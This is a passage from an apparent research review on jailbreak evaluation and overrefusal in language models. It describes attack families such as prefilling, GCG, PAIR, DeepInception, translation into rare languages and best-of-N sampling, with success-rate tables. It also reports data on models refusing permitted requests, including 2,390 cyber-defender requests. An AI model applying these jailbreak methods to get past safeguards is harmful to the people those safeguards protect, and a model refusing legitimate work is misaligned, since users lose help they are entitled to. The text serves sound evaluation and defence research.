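Prefilling differs from these attacks because the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, but users of a hosted model can only if the provider accepts partly written answers. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats prefilling as a separate threat model. Its defence lowered the average ASR under prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the attack still succeeded on at least 83.5% of requests to Llama 3 8B.

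Prefilling requires almost no computation, and its ASR measures how much a model's safety depends on the opening words of its answer. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports near-perfect success on most recent open models when an attacker can try every variant, even on models that resist plain harmful requests well. A developer can treat prefilling as less important if it offers its model only through a hosted service that doesn't allow prefilling, but not if it publishes the weights.

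### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared attacks from all the main families on the same requests. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. Three judges scored the responses:

- a list of refusal keywords
- a classifier that other researchers had trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses
- Qwen3-30B, a larger open model, which followed the StrongREJECT rubric and counted scores above 0.5 as successes

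Three of the attacks have not yet come up in detail. The low-resource-language attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. DeepInception uses a fixed template to request nested science fiction, and the in-context attack puts examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. The table gives averages over the three models, calculated from Nguyen and colleagues' published rates.

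| Attack | Responses per request | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 1, after 100 search steps | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| GCG | 1, after 250 search steps | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Iterative rewriting | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
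| In-context examples | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Plain request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation has the highest success rate of the eight attacks when scored by keywords or the classifier, but the lowest when scored by the StrongREJECT-style judge. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they give the attacker nothing useful. For DeepInception, the classifier counted no responses as successful, while the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 37%. No one labelled these responses by hand, so either score could be wrong.

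Success rates also vary widely between models, which the averages do not show. AutoDAN succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama 2, as scored by the StrongREJECT-style judge. Vicuna complied with 24% of the plain requests, so part of every attack's success rate against it is not due to the attack.

Nguyen and colleagues then reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing their attempt budgets, keeping the StrongREJECT-style judge. In the main test, iterative rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%, while DeepInception got a single response and scored 32%. When the researchers cut rewriting to one search and gave DeepInception five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, so the number of responses is not the only cause of the reversal.

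The DeepInception result also suggests that some requests were much harder than others. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed for about 85% of requests, but the actual figure was 66%.

The researchers also sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. Sending each request once had given an ASR of 0% with all three judges. With 100 samples, the ASR was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT-style judge. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. The best of the eight attacks on Llama 2, DeepInception, reached only 30% with the StrongREJECT-style judge. The attacks were sampled far fewer times, so they may be better per attempt. But researchers can't tell from an attack's ASR whether the disguise helped unless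 they also send the plain request equally often.

The study has serious limits, so it can't settle which attack is best. The three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two of them date from 2023. Nobody repeated the full experiment to measure variation between runs, so the order of attacks that are a few points apart, such as GCG, iterative rewriting and PAIR in the last column, means little. Nobody checked the StrongREJECT-style judge against independent human labels in this setting either. The same Qwen3-30B model also wrote the persuasive prompts and judged PAIR's intermediate attempts, which might have favoured those attacks. None of these limits could plausibly explain a 93-point gap between judges.

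### Success against calls, computation and samples

Any single budget favours some attacks over others, so several teams plot success against effort. He et al. measured effort by the number of calls to the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while best-of-N, which sends randomly altered copies of a request until one works, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found a similar dependence on effort in attacks that span several conversation turns, some of which succeeded much less often when the researchers limited the number of interactions.

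Calls are easy to count, even on a hosted model, but the computation they require varies greatly. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures every attack in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Processing text takes roughly 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations. A template attempt takes one response from the target and one run of the judge. PAIR adds a run of the attacker model. Each GCG step adds computation equal to about 131 runs of the target on the prompt, which covers testing 128 candidate replacements and computing a gradient.

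The team then measured how much computation each attack needed to break half of the HarmBench requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 18 times as much as templates. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version to the 7-billion-parameter one, the computation needed rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. After ten steps, GCG's ASR fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while that of templates fell only from 99% to 94%. A developer who tested only with GCG would conclude that the larger model was considerably safer, although templates, which need much less computation, still broke nearly every request.

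GCG usually runs for hundreds of steps, so these ten-step figures understate what it can do. Measuring only computation also leaves out other factors, such as the risk that a provider will notice the attack and close the account. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates the attacker's cost in dollars by multiplying the price of an attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks tried and the number of attempts needed to test each one. The search ends when the attacker finds a jailbreak that works on a set share of requests in a domain. This measure suits an attacker who wants a reusable method better than one who wants an answer to a single question, for whom ASR is more appropriate.

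An attack can use computation to improve a prompt or to sample more answers to it. Beyer and colleagues found that most optimization attacks use almost all of it on the prompt. One GCG step takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens, and one AutoDAN step as much as sampling 322. Yet the usual evaluation samples only one answer, at the end. Shifting computation to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 points without increasing the total computation. The next table shows GCG's success rate after 250 steps on their four models, with one sampled answer and with 50.

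| Model | 1 answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a compliant opening | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence against jailbreaks | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 when the attacker samples one answer per request, but less robust when the attacker samples 50. The two hardened models in the bottom rows look almost equally safe with one answer, but with 50, one of them fails on about half of the requests.

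Searching for a better prompt can raise the attack success rate (ASR) more than sampling extra answers to the plain request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain request reached an ASR of 46% with 50 answers and 65% with 1,000, while GCG's prompts reached 79% with 50. But when Beyer and colleagues compared later prompts with the first one in each search, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved. The other attacks therefore probably owed much of their success to extra attempts or a good starting prompt. Even GCG mainly reduced the share of refusals, and did not make the answers that got through much more harmful.

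Extra samples can help some attacks more than others. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that success grew slowly with the number of samples for unaltered requests, but exponentially with an injected adversarial prompt. The gap between two attacks at ten samples is therefore a poor predictor of the gap at 1,000.

### Success across settings

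An attack's name usually covers many possible configurations, and researchers often report only the best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, recommend also reporting the mean over all configurations tested, along with union coverage, the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. To show how far the headline figure is from a typical result, they calculate:

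variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

PAIR was tested on Mistral 7B in nine configurations, which combined three sets of instructions for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of 100 HarmBench requests and the mean was 39.7%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.42. With three rounds, at least one of the three sets of instructions succeeded on 88% of the requests. The gap between the best and the mean was larger for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a code and sends the request in it. Across 36 configurations, the best success rate was 81% and the mean was 16%, and at least one configuration succeeded on every request.

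With a single round, Maple and colleagues' three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. They conclude that different configurations expose different weaknesses. However, three independent attempts with those chances would succeed on about 49%, so the figures are also consistent with the simpler explanation that more attempts produce more successes. Running one set of instructions three times might have helped just as much. Union coverage is still useful to a defender if the number of attempts behind it is clear.

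### Why a tuned model must be attacked afresh

A developer who tests a tuned model only with prompts that jailbroke the original is running a transferred attack. Results between different models show that such attacks can miss many jailbreaks that a direct attack would find. PAIR succeeded on 73% of requests when Chao and colleagues ran it directly against Gemini Pro, but only 25% of the prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked on Gemini. Of the GCG prompts that worked on Vicuna, 57% also worked on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. Searching longer on the original model may not help. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved GCG's text from one open model to another, its attack success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%, however long the search had run.

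Two versions of one model resemble each other far more than Vicuna and Gemini do, so old prompts will usually transfer better between them. FAR.AI, a research organization, describes an extreme case in *Security Stress Test*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request in the test, yet a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked on it unchanged. Replaying old prompts is therefore an easy way to find weaknesses that have survived. But if the prompts fail, the developer learns little, for two reasons.

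Almost any further training may stop text optimized to jailbreak a model from working, even if an equally effective replacement is easy to find. Tuning can also make the model vulnerable to new jailbreaks, such as role-play prompts, which may not appear in a collection of prompts that worked on the old model.

Keeping only successful prompts adds a statistical bias. Suppose an attack finds working prompts for 60 of 100 requests, and each prompt has some chance of failing when sent again. Perhaps 45 would succeed if they were sent to the same model a second time. A developer who sees 45 successes on the tuned model might therefore think it had become more robust, even if the tuning had no effect. Sending the prompts to both versions again would remove this bias but would not reveal new weaknesses.

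Defences have repeatedly proved weaker against attacks designed to beat them than their original evaluations suggested. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks specifically against 12 published defences. Most had originally reported ASRs near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares attacks selected without regard to a defence with attacks selected to get past it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the risk remaining after the defence was 0.57 for the first kind and 0.87 for the second on Gemma 3, and 0.48 and 0.64 on Gemma 4. On Qwen 3.8 both were about 0.04, so adapting the attack doesn't always matter, but finding that out required testing adapted attacks.

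### A fair before-and-after test

A developer testing with fixed templates should use the whole collection, because a test limited to the templates that worked best on the original model will miss any that began to work only after the tuning.

For attacks that search, the developer should hold fixed the attacker model and its instructions, the starting text, and the number of searches and rounds, as well as the requests, model settings and attempt budget. If the developer adjusts the attack's settings to suit one version, they should put equal effort into adjusting them for the other. They should also run the attack on each version several times with different random choices, since one lucky search could look like an effect of tuning. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each configuration ten times.

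PAIR and TAP can also make the tuned model look more robust than it is, because they stop searching when their internal judge scores a response as a success. If the tuned model discusses harmful topics without giving real help, that judge may wrongly score the response as a success and end the search early. A stricter final judge will then record a failure, even if a longer search would have succeeded. The developer can check for this by letting some searches continue after the first reported success and scoring all the responses.

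Testing equal numbers of plain harmful requests and jailbreak attempts shows whether tuning has weakened the model's resistance to disguises or made it more likely to answer harmful requests in general. If the success rates for 50 plain requests and 50 jailbreak attempts both rise by ten percentage points after tuning, the disguise may have little to do with the change.

*TRACE* (2026) combines effort and success by dividing the average effort per request by the ASR, which gives the average effort per successful jailbreak. It then divides this figure for a defended model by the figure for the undefended one. A developer can instead divide the tuned model's figure by the original model's. If an attack on the original model averages 20 queries per request and succeeds on 40% of requests, each success takes an average of 50 queries. If the attack averages 15 queries on the tuned model and succeeds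 on 60%, each success takes 25. The ratio is 0.5, meaning that a successful jailbreak takes half as many queries, although the ASR rose by only 20 points.

The developer should report each attack family separately. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and a version of it that had further safety training, running each attack afresh on both:

| Attack, after ten steps | Qwen3-4B | With safety training |
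|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |
| Average | 73% | 75% |

The average success rate barely moves, although the model became much easier to break with GCG and harder to break with PAIR. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contained attacks in ordinary language but nothing like GCG's gibberish. The direction of the change also depends on how the attack families are weighted. With two attacks like PAIR and one like GCG, the average would fall from 77% to 72%.

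A loss of resistance can also be concentrated in the attack that needs the fewest resources. The same team tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Between the last two stages, GCG's ASR rose from 52% to 54% and PAIR's from 75% to 79%, but the ASR of templates rose from 67% to 90%. An attacker who can choose between families will pick the one that works, so the worst result matters more than the average. Even the worst result may not reveal a loss if an attack already succeeds almost every time. PAIR broke 98% of requests on the original Qwen3-4B, so no tuning could have raised its ASR by more than two points. The developer then has to compare the two versions at a smaller attack budget, where the ASR can still rise.

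## Overrefusal benchmarks and comparisons across models

A developer who wants to know how much reducing overrefusal weakens jailbreak resistance must measure overrefusal as carefully as attack success. Overrefusal is usually measured by counting how many pseudo-harmful prompts the model refuses. Test sets differ in who decides that a prompt is harmless and how strictly they judge it.

### Who decides that a prompt is harmless

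*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word in an innocent sense, and others ask about video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers changed these questions as little as possible to make 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes one about killing a person. The unsafe questions show whether a model does well on the safe ones only because it answers everything.

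Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended this design in XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of twelve types. Language models drafted the prompts, and the researchers filtered and corrected them. A companion set places 600 prompts in 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or an ethics course. Each prompt is safe within its scenario but often unsafe outside it. Because attackers also wrap harmful requests in fiction, whether a refusal here is a mistake depends partly on the developer's policy. Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably refuse some fictional requests to block simple jailbreaks.

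Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, built OKTest from a list of more than a thousand sensitive words. GPT-4 wrote safe questions containing the words, and the researchers checked them by hand, leaving 300 for testing and 50 in reserve. The harmless half of JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 requests that Chao and colleagues matched by topic to the benchmark's harmful ones.

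PHTest, by An and colleagues, has 3,260 prompts, according to *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024). A program generates the prompts and can target them at a particular model. An and colleagues put ambiguous prompts in a separate "controversial" category instead of labeling every prompt safe or unsafe.

OR-Bench is far larger, so it relies on language models to judge which prompts are safe. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write about 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one into five milder versions. GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70b and Gemini-1.5-pro then voted on whether each version was safe. If they voted a prompt unsafe, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the prompt could still qualify if the three models judged the answer safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000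 that at least three large models refused.

Cui and colleagues estimate that the voters pass 16% of toxic prompts and reject 4% of safe ones. If 10% of the candidates were toxic, which the team considers too high, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic. That is about 1,450 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset contains. The hard subset could have a much higher toxic share because it was selected from prompts that models refused, and models refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones.

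People made the final selection for FalseReject-Test, but by a looser standard. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write prompts that look harmful and another to criticize them. A prompt was kept only if at least one of four other models refused it and a further check found it harmless. Human annotators then selected about 1,100 prompts that seem sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context. Unlike a question about killing a Python process, such a prompt may have a dangerous reading as well as an innocent one.

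### The same models on five sets

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on five of these prompt sets, using random samples of 1,000 prompts from the larger sets. The table shows the refusal rates of five of the models and the average for all eight.

| Model | XSTest | PHTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6% | 39.8% | 38.3% | 23.1% | 84.3% |
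| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2% | 25.6% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.2% | 10.2% | 14.7% | 5.3% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6% | 5.8% | 15.7% | 4.3% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2% | 6.3% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 18.3% |
| Average of all eight | 12.1% | 14.0% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 40.6% |

The average refusal rate is more than six times as high on FalseReject-Test as on OR-Bench. A reduction of five percentage points would remove most of the refusals on OR-Bench but only about an eighth of those on FalseReject-Test. A reported five-point drop in overrefusal is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer names the benchmark.

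Selecting prompts by refusal probably explains much of the difference. The same effect appears within OR-Bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of a sample from the full set in Zhang and colleagues' test but 43.8% of the hard subset in Cui and colleagues' test. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because Command R+ and a version of Mistral 7B had the lowest refusal rates on FalseReject-Test even though they were among the four models whose refusals decided which prompts to keep for it.

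The ranking of models also depends on the benchmark. Of the eight models, Llama 3.3 70B has the second-highest refusal rate on XSTest and the lowest on PHTest. Its refusal rate is slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on XSTest but less than a quarter of Claude's on PHTest. A developer could make either model look better by choosing which benchmark to report.

Overrefusal is less sensitive to sampling than attack success is. When Cui and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the refusal rate of Claude 3 Haiku on the hard subset fell only from 96.2% to 95.5%.

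### Partial compliance

Many responses are neither a refusal nor a full answer. When asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 said it could not promote harmful activities, then suggested ways to pass the time. Röttger and colleagues call this a partial refusal. They read every response and found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 22%, so its overrefusal rate is 38% or 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

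A partial answer can also be the best response to an ambiguous request. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort responses into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. Safe partial compliance means that the model recognizes the danger and leaves out harmful content but still helps. Their Useful Safety Rate (USR) counts such responses as successes on both kinds of prompt:

USR on harmful prompts = (direct refusals + safe partial compliance) / all harmful prompts

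USR on harmless prompts = (full compliance + safe partial compliance) / all harmless prompts

On FalseReject-Test, Llama 3.1 405B had a compliance rate of 56% and a USR of 75%. About 18% of its responses were therefore safe partial answers, and about 25% were direct refusals. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a compliance rate of 88% and a USR of 99.7%, so it almost never refused outright. The two rates differed by 30 to 40 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 models but by less than 15 for GPT-4o, which mostly either complied or refused.

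The USR can reward evasiveness. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to every prompt would score 100% on both versions, even though users with simple harmless questions would get worse answers than they needed. The score also depends on the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detecting harmful content in partial answers. Zhang and colleagues had nine people label each of 500 responses, and the judge's labels matched the majority label on 92.5% of them.

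### When one keyword list scores both measures

Some researchers look for the same refusal phrases in responses to harmful and harmless prompts. The two measures then become:

ASR = 1 − (share of harmful prompts whose response contains a refusal phrase)

overrefusal = share of harmless prompts whose response contains a refusal phrase

The ASR is now just the rate of non-refusal on harmful prompts, so a model that declines in its own words looks jailbroken.

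Differences in how models word their refusals can also create an apparent trade-off. Suppose two models each decline 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Model A always uses a stock apology. Model B uses one in 60% of its refusals, and in the rest it explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative. Scored with the keyword list, A has an ASR of 10% and an overrefusal rate of 10%, while B has rates of 46% and 6%. Model B therefore appears slightly more helpful and much less safe, although the two models decline equally often.

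Counting refusals by keyword can make the gap between two models look much larger than it is. In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues tested Mistral 7B with a system prompt that asks for safe behaviour. It fully or partially refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts by their hand count, but only 67% by their keyword method. GPT-4 refused 99.5% by hand count and 96% by keywords. The gap between the two models was therefore 3 points by hand count and 29 by keywords.

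Keyword matching can also misclassify answers as refusals. GPT-4 began its answer about disposing of a dead hamster by saying it was sorry to hear about the pet, and the keyword method counted this as a refusal. OR-Bench's keyword list includes "It's important to note" and "I understand", which can open a helpful answer. A model that adds caveats to everything may appear both safer and more prone to overrefusal than it is, which strengthens the correlation between the two measures across models.

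Cui and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by using GPT-4 to detect refusals on the hard subset and the toxic prompts. But when Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify XSTest responses, it missed most partial refusals and declined to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful responses.

### Correlations on plain harmful requests

On OR-Bench, models that refuse more toxic prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones (correlation 0.89), but the exceptions are as informative as the overall trend. The next table uses the harmless prompts from the hard subset. Its last column gives d′, a measure of how well refusals separate harmful from harmless prompts, calculated from the published rates.

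| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 0.6% | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, January 2024 version | 12.7% | 37.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo, April 2024 version | 12.7% | 3.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% | 2.4 |

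GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo refuse the same share of harmless prompts, but GPT-3.5-turbo answers about eleven times as many toxic ones. GPT-4-turbo had some advantage because it was one of the three models whose votes decided which prompts were harmless. But Gemini 1.5 Pro also voted, and it refused 88% of those prompts.

The Llama models show how a correlation can mislead. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3.1 70B, refusals of harmless prompts fell by 93 percentage points and answers to toxic prompts rose by 30. The newer model also separates the two kinds of prompt much better, with d′ rising from 1.0 to 2.4, so the change was more than a simple trade. Its threshold for refusing is far less cautious, however. With the same d′, Meta could have kept answers to toxic prompts at 3% and still refused only about 30% of the harmless ones. The figures exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because Cui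 and colleagues selected the hard prompts from those that large models of the time refused.

In smaller studies too, models that refuse fewer safe prompts usually refuse fewer unsafe ones, with exceptions. In Yuan and colleagues' test of four models on XSB, DeepSeek-R1 refused the fewest safe prompts (4%) and the fewest unsafe ones (81%). Qwen2-VL, which also handles images, refused the most of both, with 27% of safe prompts and 91% of unsafe ones. The 27% comes from the itemized results, but the paper's text gives 57%. On XSTest, Mistral 7B without a safety prompt refused 2% of safe prompts and 36% of unsafe ones, counting partial refusals. GPT-4 was the exception, refusing 8% of safe prompts and 99.5% of unsafe ones.

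Zhang and colleagues' results for 29 models on FalseReject-Test suggest that larger or more capable models don't necessarily overrefuse less. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78% of the prompts, while Llama 3.1 405B complied with 56%. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both complied with fewer than half. Models also differ in which prompts they refuse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused. The comparison covers only harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the more compliant models are easier to jailbreak.

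Changing one model's system prompt gives better evidence than comparing different models. When Cui and colleagues told four models to be both helpful and safe, all four refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. The increase in overrefusal that comes with added caution therefore varies a great deal between models.

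Defences against jailbreaks can cause overrefusal. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) summarizes the finding from PHTest that many of these defences increase refusals of harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues found the same for most of the defences they added to GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 70B. These results don't show that reducing overrefusal weakens resistance to jailbreaks, since a developer may be able to remove the mistaken refusals without weakening the defences.

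### Correlations on adversarial prompts

Nearly all the safety scores so far come from plain harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is an important exception. Experienced human attackers wrote its 500 disguised requests about weapons, political violence and crime, and each is paired with a benign request on the same subject. For example, one adversarial prompt asks for an updated version of a famous 1950 robbery in which the thieves defeat modern security systems, and the benign one asks for an account of the original robbery.

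Each adversarial prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains specific harmful content. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. The share of "yes" answers is the response's harm score. The tested model's risk score is the average harm score over all prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. A fourth model counts refusals of the benign prompts.

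Scale Labs' *Fortress*, the public leaderboard, uses a larger collection of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts and lists both scores for 26 models. They have a rank correlation of −0.78, calculated from the listed figures, so models that refuse fewer benign prompts tend to give more harmful help when attacked. Eight of the models show how much variation remains:

| Model | Risk score | Benign prompts refused |
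|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.4 | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 with thinking | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.0 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version | 61.7 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

This is the best evidence from comparisons between models that low overrefusal and weak jailbreak resistance go together, but models with similar overrefusal rates can still differ widely in resistance. Half of the 26 models refuse fewer than 3% of the benign prompts, and their risk scores range from 25 to 74. Claude Opus 4 with thinking refuses about as few benign prompts as GPT-4o, but its risk score is roughly half as high.

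The benchmark has several weaknesses. Most of the benign prompts are easy, so small differences in overrefusal reflect only a few responses (one percentage point is five prompts). Attackers developed the adversarial prompts by probing models from several companies in March and April 2025, which may have made the prompts more effective against those models and closely related ones. These prompts are also fixed, so the scores don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to a particular model. Finally, the risk score depends partly on a model's knowledge, so if two models comply equally often, the one with more knowledge of weapons will tend to score higher.

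Current models have much lower risk scores than most 2025 models. Scale Labs lists GPT 6.2 Astra at 13.4, Gemini 4 Neon at 14.2, Claude Fable 5.2 at 15.6, and the Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max at 18.7 and 21.3. It gives no overrefusal scores for them, so the leaderboard can't show whether companies lowered the risk scores by making models refuse more. Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity with the prompts, 500 of which have been public since 2025.

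Filters outside the model cause another problem. Scale Labs records a harm score of zero when a provider's filter blocks an adversarial prompt, but doesn't count it as a refusal when the filter blocks a benign one. A provider could therefore lower its risk score with a crude filter that also stopped many legitimate users, without raising its overrefusal score.

Other 2026 work measures both safety and overrefusal on newer models. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool-using model whose safety score on FORTRESS (100 minus the risk score) was 58.4 without the system message that its developer adds automatically and 67.0 with it. With the message, the model answered 96.4% of the benign prompts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) combines FORTRESS and WildJailbreak, which includes jailbreak-style prompts, with five overrefusal sets. Overrefusal rates differ widely between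 such sets, so using several is a sensible precaution. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) adapts the paired prompts from FORTRESS to South Korea.

### Refusals to cyber defenders

Requests from real users are a useful check on prompts that researchers designed to provoke refusals. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All had a legitimate defensive purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

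The most important tasks had some of the highest refusal rates, at 44% for making systems more secure and 34% for analysing malicious software, while the models refused no requests to analyse logs. When a request contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% otherwise. When a request explicitly claimed authorization, such as by saying that the user was on the defending team, they refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% otherwise. They refused 50% of requests that had both an attack-related word and a claim of authorization.

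The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with attacks because attackers make them too. To test this, they rewrote refused requests without the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But because they rewrote only refused requests, the rate could only fall, and some requests might have succeeded on a second try without rewriting. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI, Campbell (2026) attributes the refusals to the models' reliance on surface vocabulary. The paper's own analysis is less clear-cut, because a classifier that used only attack-related words and claims of authorization predicted refusals barely better than chance, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them well.

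The study's refusal rates are probably too high. In a sample of 200 responses, the text patterns used to detect refusals flagged 50%, while people flagged 35%. The three models date from 2024, and the study includes no jailbreaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused defenders most often, also has by far the lowest FORTRESS risk score of the three, but three models are too few to establish a relationship. The study is most useful here for identifying a hard case. If models do treat a claim of authorization as a warning sign, training them to believe it would help real defenders but also anyone pretending to be one.

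### Why a correlation cannot predict the effect of tuning

Successive models from one company are more alike than models from different companies, but comparing them still gives conflicting results. On FORTRESS, refusals of benign prompts fell from 21.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the risk score nearly tripled. With Claude Sonnet 4, the risk score then fell by about 14 points, while refusals rose by less than one point. On OR-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 47 points lower than Claude 3 Opus's, but it answered toxic prompts at a rate only about one point higher.

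Releases also differ in pretraining data, size and ability to reason, and any of these could affect both scores. Knight and colleagues suggest, for instance, that OpenAI's reasoning models resist attacks better than its GPT models because of deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. If so, the difference in robustness between o3 and GPT-4o is weak evidence of how robustness would change if OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse more or o3 to refuse less.

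A common cause could produce the correlation between overrefusal and jailbreak robustness without either affecting the other. A company that worries about misuse may train its models to refuse readily and also spend more on testing them against jailbreaks. Its models would then score high on both measures, and removing the mistaken refusals might not make them easier to jailbreak. The published scores could look the same if jailbreaks fail because of a model's general tendency to refuse, but in that case removing the mistaken refusals would make the model easier to jailbreak.

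OR-Bench also measures safety with plain requests, not jailbreaks. Cui and colleagues compared its toxic prompts with AdvBench on seven models and found that the two ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991. OR-Bench's safety score therefore provides little more evidence about jailbreaks than AdvBench does. To find out whether a general tendency to refuse stops jailbreaks, researchers have to change how readily one model refuses and keep everything else the same.

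## Why fewer refusals might or might not weaken robustness

Making a language model refuse less could leave its resistance to jailbreaks intact or damage it badly, depending on how the model produces refusals. A threshold model, with round numbers invented for illustration, shows how both outcomes are possible.

### A threshold model

Suppose that a model gives every request a harm score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0. Plain harmful requests have a mean of 3, and attacked ones have a mean of 2, because the jailbreak makes them look less harmful. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 1. If t is the threshold and μ is the mean for one kind of request, then:

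share of requests answered = Φ(t − μ)

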